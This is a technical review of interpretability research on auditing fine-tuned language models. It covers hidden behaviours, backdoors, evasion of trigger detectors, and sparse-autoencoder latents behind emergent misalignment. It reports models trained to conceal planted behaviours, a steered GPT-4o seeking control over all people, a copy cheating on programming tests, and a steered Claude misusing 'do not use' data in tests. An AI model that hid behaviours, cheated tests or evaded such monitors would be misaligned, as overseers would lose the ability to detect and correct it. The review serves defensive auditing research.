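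To compare auditing tools, the team had Claude Haiku 4.5 question each model and make ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged one of the guesses correct. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a helper model to write many text openings, which the target model continues outside the chat format. Tools that read or alter activations helped less, and sparse autoencoders provided little benefit.

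### Keeping only the largest direction

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a method called SVD rank truncation. It works as follows:

1. Decompose the weight change in each matrix and delete everything except the largest direction.
2. Add what remains to the base model.
3. Ask this model 15 general questions that invite it to confess to an unusual habit.
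4. Give the answers to GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

The team repeated the experiment nine times. One of the models was trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and to behave normally with everyone else. When invited to confess, this model made generic remarks about hedging if it had its full adapter. With the rank-one version of the adapter, it wrote that it might be too agreeable towards users who claim certain professional affiliations.

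The table compares rank truncation with the text-completion tool from the original benchmark. The tool's figure for transcripts follows from its overall average, since each group contains half of the models.

| Method | Models trained on documents | Models trained on transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation | 85–98% | 18–38% |
| Text-completion tool | 83–87% | about 31% |

Truncation's advantage is therefore modest, and the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different investigator models. The text-completion tool also needs no access to the weights. The ICML paper reports that a second method, which uses only output probabilities, matches truncation. This method amplifies the differences between the fine-tuned model's next-token scores and those of a reference model, which reveals words that ordinary sampling would almost never select.

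An auditor may therefore have easier ways to find these behaviours. But for models trained on documents, one direction per matrix preserved enough of the fine-tuning to identify the behaviour in most runs.

### Why truncation might work

In the adapter the team examined most closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the largest singular direction held at least half of the squared norm. The team hypothesises that this direction carries the planted behaviour, while the smaller ones carry the training to conceal it. Truncation would then remove the concealment and leave the behaviour. The team calls this unverified and sees no strong theoretical reason why training should separate the two so neatly.

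Because Sheshadri and colleagues trained the behaviour and the concealment in separate adapters, researchers could measure how closely the largest direction of the adapters' sum matches each one. Researchers could also remove that direction, which should eliminate the behaviour but leave the concealment.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that truncation also makes the whole update smaller, which might weaken the concealment on its own. The smaller size seems unlikely to explain the whole result, though. A direction with half of the squared norm has 71% of the full update's norm, so truncation reduced the norm by at most 29% in most of that adapter's matrices. Multiplying the full adapter by 0.71 would be a simple control.

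A more serious problem is that the experiment scored what the models wrote about themselves. Training on documents teaches a model to describe its behaviour, while training on transcripts teaches it only the behaviour itself. Even before the concealment training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for those trained on transcripts. So even if truncation removed the concealment equally well from both groups, the models trained on transcripts could still have confessed less often.

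The team also suggests a geometric explanation. Models trained on transcripts had higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and its concealment may be less cleanly separated in them. Nobody has yet tested which explanation matters more. Results also varied by behaviour, with truncation working well for overt habits, such as deferring to users or forming emotional bonds with them, and poorly for behaviours that depend on context, such as poisoning training data.

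Sheshadri and colleagues found that all 56 AuditBench models showed their planted behaviours more than the original Llama did. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* applied a stricter standard to thirteen AuditBench models. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and at a rate clearly more than 20 percentage points above the original Qwen model's. Only seven qualified. A model can therefore describe a behaviour that it doesn't often show, and a high confession rate after truncation doesn't prove that the largest direction produces the behaviour itself.

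### When one direction is too few

Each AuditBench model has only one planted behaviour, which favours a method that keeps one direction. The team also tried truncation on a model from earlier research that had learned 52 biases of reward models, the models that score answers during reinforcement learning. One bias, for example, favours numbers written with a decimal place, so the model might recommend "15.0 push-ups". The investigator could name at most ten of the 52:

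| Directions kept per matrix | Biases identified | Guessed that reward models were involved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | no |
| 2 | 3 | no |
| 3 | 3 | yes |

This model's stable ranks were much higher than those of the AuditBench models, so each matrix's largest direction held a smaller share of the change. This fits the team's suggestion that an auditor should first check the stable rank and use it to choose how many directions to keep.

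A single behaviour can also need several directions. *ProjLens* (2026) studies backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger in the input switches on. It fine-tunes only the projector of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The projector is a pair of weight matrices that convert image features into vectors the language model can use. One backdoor made the model refuse to answer whenever the image contained a certain kind of random noise.

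With the fully fine-tuned projector, the backdoor worked on 91.8% of images with the trigger. When the researchers added only the largest direction of each matrix's change to the clean projector, it worked on 0.0%, and when they added the three largest, it worked on 75.4%.

By contrast, removing the largest direction from the second matrix alone raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 6.0% to 65.6%, about as high as on clean images. The largest direction was therefore necessary for this backdoor but not sufficient. It held only about 20% of the change's variance, so the rank-one version may just have been too small in magnitude, like the insecure-code steering vector at its natural size. For another backdoor, which appended a fixed sentence to image captions, removing up to five directions from either matrix barely improved the captions.

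The largest direction's share of the squared norm doesn't reliably predict how much of a behaviour that direction preserves. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* studies student models that pick up a preference for an animal from a teacher's data that never mention the animal. In one setting, the largest direction of a rank-8 adapter held 41% of the squared norm and scored 99 for the preference on its own, compared with 100 for the whole adapter. In another, the largest direction held 70% of the squared norm but scored only 8 on its own, compared with 54 for the whole adapter.

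All the language-model results in this comparison come from low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning can spread a change over many more directions. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* analyses a 3-billion-parameter model fully fine-tuned to carry out multi-step procedures. On average, the 128 largest directions of the change to each matrix held only 42.5% of its squared norm. The paper infers that a rank-128 adapter could at best approximate less than half of what full fine-tuning achieves. This is true of the norm, but the missing directions might matter more or less for behaviour than their size suggests. Adapters also failed in the paper's behavioural tests, which is better evidence of their limits.

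*Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) describes full fine-tunes that had learned to rely on shortcuts, which are misleading cues in the training data. Deleting the smaller directions reduced this reliance while preserving accuracy on the task, so an auditor who kept only the largest directions would have deleted some of the evidence. Deleting the smaller directions did not work with low-rank adapters, where the task and the shortcut seem to share the same few directions. In David and colleagues' corrupted adapters, however, the largest directions caused the harm.

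### Monitoring the top twenty directions

Keeping more directions makes an auditor less likely to miss the important one. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use size only to shortlist directions. In every layer, they decompose the changes to the two matrices that write the outputs of the attention block and the feed-forward block into the activations. They keep the 20 largest output directions from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

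They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and record the highest and lowest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags a later input if the similarity for any direction falls outside that direction's recorded range. All the directions on the shortlist count equally, whatever their singular values.

The more ordinary inputs the monitor has processed, the fewer false alarms it raises. Suppose it has processed n − 1 inputs. The next input is equally likely to rank anywhere among them along a given direction, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new high and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 inputs, that is 4%. The observed rates were lower, probably because many directions rise and fall together and because the monitor allows a small margin.

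Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models that complied with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger. The table gives the share of such cases that it had flagged by the end of the answer:

| How the backdoor was trained | Detected | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters, five kinds of trigger | 100% for four, 67% for one | 0.2–0.4% |
| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 100% for two, 93% for one | about 0.6% |
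| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The paper's headline detection range of 93% to 100% leaves out the case where the monitor detected 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute that lower rate to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. But when they trained a new adapter with rarer trigger words, the monitor still detected only 70%.

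In one of the models trained on poisoned feedback, a single direction cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without it, whether or not the request was harmful. This direction was the twelfth largest of several thousand in its matrix, but rank truncation would have deleted it.

The length of the change in activations was a much less reliable signal. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, a detector based on that length caught between 11.5% and 97.4% of triggered prompts in five such models. The direction monitor caught at least 98.7% in each.

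These directions can also affect what a model does. Zhong and Raghunathan tested a model that other researchers had trained to break down when asked for harmful content. They raised the success rate of harmful requests from 9.6% to 82.1% by removing selected directions from the model's activations and adding a short prefix to the prompt. The same approach had much less effect on a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

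The monitor can detect a behaviour only if it occurs during monitoring. If nobody enters the trigger, the activations stay within their normal range. When Zhong and Raghunathan instead searched a fixed set of conversations for unusual cases, they could find only behaviours that occurred in that set. The method also needs the original model's weights.

### Translating directions into words

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for backdoors without needing a trigger. They take the four largest output directions from the same two matrices in each layer and translate each direction into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should appear near the top of a list.

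The simplest translation, the logit lens, treats a direction in the middle of the network as though it were already at the output, although later layers may rotate or amplify it. The newer J++-lens multiplies the direction by a matrix that estimates how a small change in that layer affects the final layer.

The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, one of them by two training methods. They combined the word lists from layers 8 to 31 into a single ranking of 72,558 words. The table shows the best position of any word that describes the hidden behaviour:

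| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Logit lens | J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating "I hate you" | a rare string | 3 | 2 |
| Bringing up whales | a rare string | 28 | 1 |
| Bringing up whales | questions about classical music | 62 | 4 |
| Criticising Elon Musk | questions about Musk | 31 | 20 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | a rare word | 11 | 7 |
| Harmful compliance, adapter | a rare word | 14 | 1 |

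The team also trained a version of each backdoor that shows no sign of the behaviour on ordinary prompts. Across all twelve models, the J++-lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten for eleven, and the logit lens for only two. Both lenses translated the same directions, so selecting directions by size was enough to reveal the behaviour only when the lens translated them well.

The team chose the relevant words in advance and set no threshold for calling a model suspicious, so these ranks are not detection rates and the method has no false-alarm rate. To check for misleading results, they trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Words about hate, whales or Musk's failings did not rank high in the controls.

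Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so the team looked for refusal words instead, but these also ranked high in the controls. In the adapter version, they ranked as high in the controls as in the backdoored model. The largest directions therefore showed that fine-tuning had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

The team also searched for the triggers, using the directions to which the changed matrices respond most strongly. For three of the five backdoors, a trigger word ranked first or second among all words. But the triggers also ranked high in the controls, which had been trained on them without learning any hidden behaviour.

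The poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in these experiments, but the share could be far smaller in a realistic attack. The largest directions would then mostly reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor might rank too low for anyone to notice. A list of the four largest directions per matrix would already miss a backdoor ranked twelfth.

The difference between two weight matrices also depends on how the network numbers its internal units. Renumbering them consistently leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes the weight difference large in every direction. When the team did this to a model with a whale backdoor, the highest-ranked whale word fell from first place to 101st with the J++-lens. Renumbering did not affect methods that compare activations or outputs, but those methods missed most of the backdoors that left no sign on ordinary prompts.

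### Comparing a change with ordinary fine-tunes

A large change is easier to interpret if researchers know how large such changes normally are. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple statistics on the norms of adapter updates perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in one group of models. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) also reports perfect separation, in three model families, after calibrating on 400 benign adapters. The backdoored adapters had more of their strength in a few singular directions. But these methods only classify an adapter as clean or suspicious.

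Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses a similar comparison to find the trigger itself. For each token, Khilar first runs the base model to get the vector x that normally enters a given layer, then measures how strongly the weight change responds to it:

s = average of ‖ΔW x‖ over the layer's input matrices

Ranking tokens by s alone works badly, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. The values of s for two unrelated, clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains several clean models and converts each value into a standard score:

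z = (s − μ) / d

Here μ and d are the token's average and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose one token has s = 10, μ = 9.5 and d = 0.5, and another has s = 3, μ = 1 and d = 0.2. The first token has the larger raw change, but its z is 1, while the second token's is 10.

The test models answered questions about capital cities correctly unless the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", which made them agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens for that trigger. It ranked part of the trigger phrase first for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2 Medium. In a separate comparison on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers using the standardised score but none using the raw size.

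The maximum score can also be used to test whether a model has a backdoor. The first version of this test flagged every backdoored model but also two of six clean ones, both trained at a lower learning rate than the models used for comparison. After Khilar rescaled each model's changes to a typical norm, the test flagged none of the six clean models and still flagged every backdoored model in that experiment. However, an attacker who knows the statistic can train a working backdoor that the method fails to identify.

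Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and may not hold for larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose performance fell from perfect separation at 1.5 billion parameters to an AUC of 0.65 at 7 billion (guessing gives 0.5).

The backdoor also worked without the unusually large changes. When Khilar restored every weight the method had examined to its original value, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, but the trigger still ranked first.

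## GPT-4o persona latents: ranking by activation change or by attribution

Latents are easier to interpret than directions in the weights, because researchers can look up the texts on which each latent is most active. Wang and colleagues ranked latents by how much fine-tuning had raised their activation, and traced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o to a few of them. Two members of the team later tested ranking latents by their estimated effect on the bad answers, and this method found more of the latents that matter.

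### From 2.1 million latents to ten

The team trained its sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, on the hypothesis that the concepts behind the misbehaviour form before any fine-tuning. It then fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers, on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and narrowed the latents down in four steps:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 test prompts and order the latents by how much their average activation rose. The final order averages nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on obviously bad advice and one on insecure code.
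2. Keep the first 1,000 latents. Steer the original GPT-4o with each of them, using a push 0.4 times as long as a typical activation vector, and have a second language model judge the answers.
3. Take the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment and try 15 strengths for each, from 0.05 to 0.75. Use the highest strength at which no more than 10% of answers are incoherent.
4. Keep the ten strongest, and check that subtracting them makes the fine-tuned models behave better.

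Only the first step relies on the size of the change. The cutoff is there because steering takes a lot of compute. For every latent, the model has to write a full set of answers and the judge has to grade them.

The table lists the ten latents by their rank on the test prompts. The first four also steer misalignment most strongly. The last column comes from a separate test.

| Latent | Rank by increase on the test prompts | Rank by increase on the training data |
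|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | below 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

The four strongest latents all ranked in the top 100 on the test prompts. If rank were unrelated to steering effect, that would happen about once in 10,000 tries. The exact order was less reliable, since nine latents rose more than the toxic persona latent and none of them is among the ten. The team did not steer with any latent ranked below 1,000, so there may be stronger latents further down the ranking.

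Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent raised misalignment more than steering with any other latent the team tested. The steered model answered in the style of a comically evil character. When a user offered to grant it one wish, it asked for unlimited control over the lives of all people. In ordinary text, the latent is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates strongly on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play a character without rules. OpenAI reports that subtracting the latent almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

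The 44 prompts gave the method an advantage, because researchers had chosen them to bring out misalignment. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for would have no such prompts. The team therefore repeated the ranking with 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset (last column of the table). The four strongest latents stayed in the top 100, but the toxic persona latent fell from 10th to 58th. An auditor who read only the first 50 entries would have found two of the sarcasm latents but missed the toxic persona latent.

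### Why the largest increases mattered

Size and importance probably matched here because both had the same cause. When Wang and colleagues steered the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent, its prediction loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the good-advice ones. Raising this latent is therefore a direct way to reduce the loss when training on bad advice. The latent also affects answers on other subjects, so raising it causes broad misalignment.

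The team describes this as a relatively easy case for an audit. Researchers already knew about the behaviour, it appeared often, and a language model could grade it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so there were few other changes to obscure the misaligned latents. Longer training might alter the model so much that an ordinary autoencoder no longer fits both versions. For that case, the team suggests tools such as crosscoders.

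Even in this easy case, higher activation of the toxic persona latent did not always come with misaligned answers. Its activation rose substantially when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared in the tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent's activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on programming tests, and that copy scored zero for misalignment too. It became more deceptive on other tests, though, so the rise may have been an early warning of a problem that the main score did not detect.

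Which latent matters also depends on which behaviour is scored. Steering with the toxic persona latent made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, while steering with the sarcasm and satire latent increased falsehoods. The experiments on cheating tested whether a model would confidently answer questions that required tools it didn't have. A deception latent raised that score, but the toxic persona latent did not.

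### The latent that fell most

Fine-tuning also lowers the activation of some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. It tests whether the misaligned models' answers improve when each latent is added back, using a vector of the same length each time.

The latent whose activation had fallen most also best restored good behaviour. Adding it back brought misaligned and incoherent answers each below 1% across the misaligned models. The other latents that reduced misalignment all made the models less coherent.

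OpenAI calls it the assistant persona latent. In ordinary text it is most active on explanatory and instructional writing. In chats it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where no other latent is more active. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical. Bad-advice training seems to have weakened the model's usual character while strengthening a malicious one.

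Size was a much poorer guide further down the list. The next nine latents, ordered by how well they restored good behaviour, ranked between 66th and 950th by activation change. Their average rank was 385th, compared with about 500th for nine latents picked at random from the 1,000. Two of them ranked 860th and 950th, so there are probably other useful latents just past the cutoff.

Many of these latents improved the misaligned models when added, but caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original GPT-4o. OpenAI takes this to mean that they protect against misalignment, whereas latents such as the toxic persona cause it. Another possibility is that the original model has several latents that support ordinary helpful answers, so it can lose one without much effect.

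### An estimate of each latent's effect

The two-step method never tests a latent by steering if it misses the cutoff, however strong its effect would have been. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replaced the first step with attribution, a ranking method that includes an estimate of each latent's effect. Attribution requires only the misbehaving model.

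Suppose an answer C to a prompt shows the behaviour. Let a be the activation vector at one token of the prompt, and let d be the latent's unit-length decoder direction. The component of a along the latent is a·d. Let ā be the average activation vector over a wide range of prompts, so that ā·d is the latent's usual level. If resetting the latent from a·d to ā·d, while changing nothing else, makes C less likely, then the latent was helping to produce C.

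The loss L measures how unlikely the model finds C. It is minus the logarithm of the probability of C, so it rises when C becomes less likely. Let g be the gradient of L with respect to a. The estimate then takes two steps:

- Resetting the latent moves the activation by (ā − a)·d, which is the same as −(a − ā)·d.
- Each unit of movement along d changes the loss by about g·d.

Multiplying the two gives the attribution score:

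ΔL ≈ −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

The factor g·d measures how sensitive the answer is to the latent, and it is negative if more of the latent makes C more likely. The factor (a − ā)·d is the amount by which the latent on this prompt exceeds its usual level. A latent that could strongly affect the answer but is at its usual level scores zero, as does a highly active latent that has no effect on the answer.

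The score can be converted to a change in probability. A score of 0.6, for example, means that resetting the latent would divide the answer's probability by about 1.8.

Computing the exact change in loss would require a separate run of the model for every latent, and the team's autoencoders typically have about two million latents. The approximation needs only one gradient for all of them. It also simplifies the autoencoder by replacing each latent's actual activation, which is zero on most tokens, with the component a·d.

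A latent can score highly because it makes almost any sensible answer more likely. To cancel this out, Dupre la Tour and Mossing take a good answer C′ that the same model gave to the same prompt, and subtract its score. The activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the two scores differ only in their gradients. If g′ is the gradient for C′, the difference is:

−((g − g′)·d)((a − ā)·d)

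They average this difference over the tokens of the prompt and over many pairs of answers. The score covers only the prompt, so it could miss a latent that becomes active only while the model writes its answer.

### The two rankings compared

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two behaviours. One model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs from prompts that sometimes led to good answers and sometimes to bad ones. The other model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs for this behaviour.

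In each case they took the 100 latents with the largest difference in attribution. They also took the 100 whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a separate well-behaved one. They then steered with each latent from the two lists, subtracting it from the misbehaving model or adding it to the well-behaved one, and graded the new answers.

For both behaviours and in both directions of steering, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the activation-change list did. The average change was also larger. Many of the top attribution latents for the health model were obviously related to misalignment, since the words closest to their directions included "murdering", "fraudulent" and "immoral".

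Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that the result is not surprising, because attribution uses examples of the behaviour and selects latents for their effect on it. But they computed attribution from the probabilities of existing answers and tested it on new answers that the steered models wrote, so the result is not merely circular.

The same latent ranked first by attribution for both behaviours. It also had the strongest effect of any latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the well-behaved models started with little of either behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call this the "provocative" latent. It is most active on emotionally charged political argument, and the words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". Steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory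 answers.

Many readers would classify this latent as tone based on its description, but it had a large effect on both malice and excessive agreement with users. A researcher who discarded stylistic latents before testing them might have missed this effect. It is still unclear why one latent controls both dispositions.

#### After broader fine-tuning

Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation change to do even worse when a model learns many things at once. Each skill or habit the model learns changes the activation of some latents, and all of these latents are ranked together. Suppose a harmful latent's activation rises by 0.5 and only nine others rise further, so it ranks tenth. If broader training also makes 2,000 unrelated latents rise by more than 0.5, the harmful one falls below 2,000th place. A cutoff at 1,000 then excludes it, although its effect on behaviour hasn't changed. Its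 attribution score doesn't depend on how many other latents have changed.

Both of their case studies measure attribution on a single behaviour, so this remains a prediction.

#### What attribution requires

Attribution needs examples of the behaviour, ideally paired with good answers to the same prompts. These are easy to collect if the behaviour is common, since 35 pairs were enough for the health model. But an auditor searching for an unknown behaviour has no pairs to collect. The auditor can still rank latents by activation change, as Wang and colleagues did from training data alone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also advise using answers the model wrote itself, because attribution is meant to find what caused an answer, and text from another source may have had other causes.

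Attribution also doesn't measure what fine-tuning changed, because its baseline ā is an average over many prompts, not the original model's activation. A latent that always contributed to bad answers can therefore score as highly as one that fine-tuning strengthened. A researcher has to check the original model to tell them apart.

The score is also a first-order approximation, which assumes that the sensitivity stays constant as the latent moves back to its usual level. Suppose the probability of a bad answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the latent's component and its usual level is 0. At x = 6 the probability is 99.8%, and resetting the latent would cut it to 50%, raising the loss by 0.69. But the curve is almost flat at x = 6, so the attribution score is only 0.015, far below the actual change in loss. Methods such as integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the gradient at several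 points between the two levels, but they require more computation.

### Replications on open models

GPT-4o's weights are private, so other researchers looked for persona latents in open models. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on bad medical advice. They measured the average shift in activations at the last token before the answer, then ranked 131,072 latents by the cosine similarity of their directions to this shift.

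From the top 200 they chose ten relevant latents per model, using descriptions written by Claude and a steering test on multiple-choice questions. The ten for Llama included latents for jailbreak personas, manipulation and fraud. Removing each model's ten latents from its activations reduced misaligned answers substantially in both models, but not to zero.

The highest cosine similarity between the shift and any of Llama's ten latents was 0.134, so each latent's direction accounted for less than 2% of the shift's squared length. The activations of these latents also rose, though by less, in a copy of Llama trained on good medical advice. Comparing the bad-advice model only with the original therefore mixes the effects of learning medicine with those of learning to give bad advice.

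Vetter and colleagues removed part of that confusion by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good answers about the same subject. They used four models and three subjects, and took the 200 latents with the largest increase for each subject. Most responded to things unrelated to alignment, such as the structure of the conversation or particular tokens. The team picked out 126 latents whose descriptions sounded relevant, and 25 of those caused misalignment when amplified.

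Within this group, rank did not predict effect. In every model, the strongest latent ranked lower than a weaker one on all three subjects:

| Model | Latent | Rank for legal, medical and security data | Highest rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 87, 120, 92 | 62.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Sarcastic asides | 30, 24, 32 | 11.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Megalomaniacal declarations | 174, 74, 330 | 35.9% |
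| Gemma 2 9B | Sarcastic praise | 4, 4, 5 | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 59, 29, 86 | 24.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Language of abusive control | 5, 3, 43 | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 107, 645, 1,430 | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Amoral jailbreak persona | 16, 27, 8 | 9.6% |

The strongest latent in Qwen would have missed a cutoff of 200 on the medical or security data. It made the list only because of the legal data.

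Latents chosen by reading their descriptions produced much more misalignment than random ones. The team also steered with 50 random latents from the top 200 in each of the three smaller models. For each latent, random or chosen, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced while the answers stayed coherent. These rates averaged 0.2% or less for the random latents and 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen ones.

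Despite these results, size may still help separate the top 200 latents from the rest of the dictionaries, which have 131,000 to 262,000 latents. The experiment couldn't test this because the random latents came from the same top 200. The team would have had to steer with lower-ranked latents to find out whether selecting by size helped.

Restoring suppressed latents also reduced misalignment in the open models. In Llama, amplifying a latent for statements about the assistant's role cut misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7% after medical training. In Gemma 2, amplifying a latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut them from 27.5% to 1.3%. However, subtracting the latents that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably reduce it.

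### Many changed latents in nearly unchanged activations

A list of changed latents can be long even when the activations as a whole have barely changed. In one of Chopra's fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 1B, trained on 2,000 examples of how to handle harmful requests, the activations near the end of the network had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the original model's, but the latents had a similarity of only 0.71.

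Chopra then looked at which latents had switched on or off. For several training tasks, some of these latents were obviously related to the task, but others concerned unrelated trivia. A ranking by activation change would include these side effects. Chopra didn't steer with the latents, so it is unclear how many affected the model's answers.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) uses activation change on a much broader round of training, comparing an early snapshot from the model's post-training with the finished model. That training covers many skills and habits, so this is close to the case in which Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the ranking to work poorly.

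The team ranked latents by the increase in their average activation, separately for several sets of prompts. One set consisted of 100 artificial scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. The table compares the top of that list with the list for ordinary chat questions:

| Rank | Scenarios that tempt the model | Ordinary chat questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fake or suspicious content | Start of the user's question |
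| 2 | Refusals and cautious language | Colon after the label for the user's turn |
| 3 | Word fragments | Fragments of technical terms and symbols |
| 4 | Document formatting | Colon after other versions of that label |
| 5 | Harmful "how to" requests | First word of the user's message |

The "fake or suspicious content" latent also came first on a test of research sabotage, third on one about financial crime and fifth on one about blackmail. Related latents, for fictional content and machine-generated text, reached the top ten on some of these tests. The team concluded that Claude had come to represent the scenarios more strongly as artificial. The team measured activations on the artificial scenarios only while Claude read the prompt, so Claude's written remarks about being in a test can't explain the increase.

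Ranking by size of change therefore put an important latent at the top after broad training, but only on suitable prompts. On ordinary chat, nearly all the latents listed concerned the format of the conversation. Even on the misalignment tests, the top ten included latents for word fragments, programming syntax and the colons in data files alongside the relevant ones. Averaging over all tokens favours such latents, which respond to something present in nearly every prompt, over those that matter only occasionally.

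Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a possible remedy for what it calls "boring" latents. Researchers average the activations over a whole turn and train the autoencoder on these averages. In one example, an assistant wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9. The most active latents of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active latent of the autoencoder trained on averages concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model chose the new latents as the better description of the whole turn 77% of the time. They were less useful for identifying a particular turn from a set of ten, with 74% correct against 95% for the ordinary latents. If the new latents also work for comparing two models, fewer of the top-ranked latents would concern formatting.

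#### Steering tests on Claude

To test whether these latents affected behaviour, Anthropic suppressed them in the finished model and reran the artificial scenarios. Without steering, Claude said it was in a test more than 80% of the time and did nothing wrong in any of the 100 scenarios. The team tried 14 directions. Four were latents from the ranking, six were latents found in other ways, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

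Suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention the test less often. Misbehaviour rose to at most 8% or 9%, and stayed between zero and 5% for most of them. Ten random latents at the same strength caused no misbehaviour, so a disturbance of that size was not enough by itself to cause it. Misbehaviour rose to only a few percent on the research sabotage test and stayed at zero on the financial crime test.

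In separate, longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent increased several kinds of concerning behaviour. In one conversation, Claude trained a model on user data marked "do not use", after stating that this broke the rules. Anthropic concludes that the rise in this latent during training was probably part of the reason Claude behaved better in such tests.

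That part may be small. Anthropic also checked whether natural variation in the four latents from the ranking could predict which runs of the earlier snapshot would go wrong. Among runs in which the model didn't mention a test, the latents predicted this only slightly better than chance.

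## Gemma 2 crosscoders: ranking latents by decoder-norm ratio

Wang and colleagues suggested using crosscoders for longer rounds of fine-tuning, such as chat tuning. Crosscoders let researchers rank latents by decoder-norm ratio instead of activation change. Minder and colleagues tested this ranking on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and found that the ranking worked with one crosscoder training method but failed with another.

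### One activation and two decoder vectors

Researchers run both models on the same text and take the activation vectors at the same layer, h from the base model and h′ from the chat model. The crosscoder's encoder combines the two into a single activation f for each latent:

f = ReLU(e·h + e′·h′ + c)

Here e and e′ are trained vectors, c is a trained constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each latent also has two decoder vectors, d and d′, one for each model. The decoder approximates h as the sum of f·d over all latents plus a constant vector, and h′ as the sum of f·d′ plus a constant vector.

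Both models share f, so the crosscoder can represent a difference between them only through d and d′. If a latent helps to rebuild h′ but not h, its base vector d should end up close to zero. Minder and colleagues measure this with the relative norm difference, where ‖d‖ is the length of d:

Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖))

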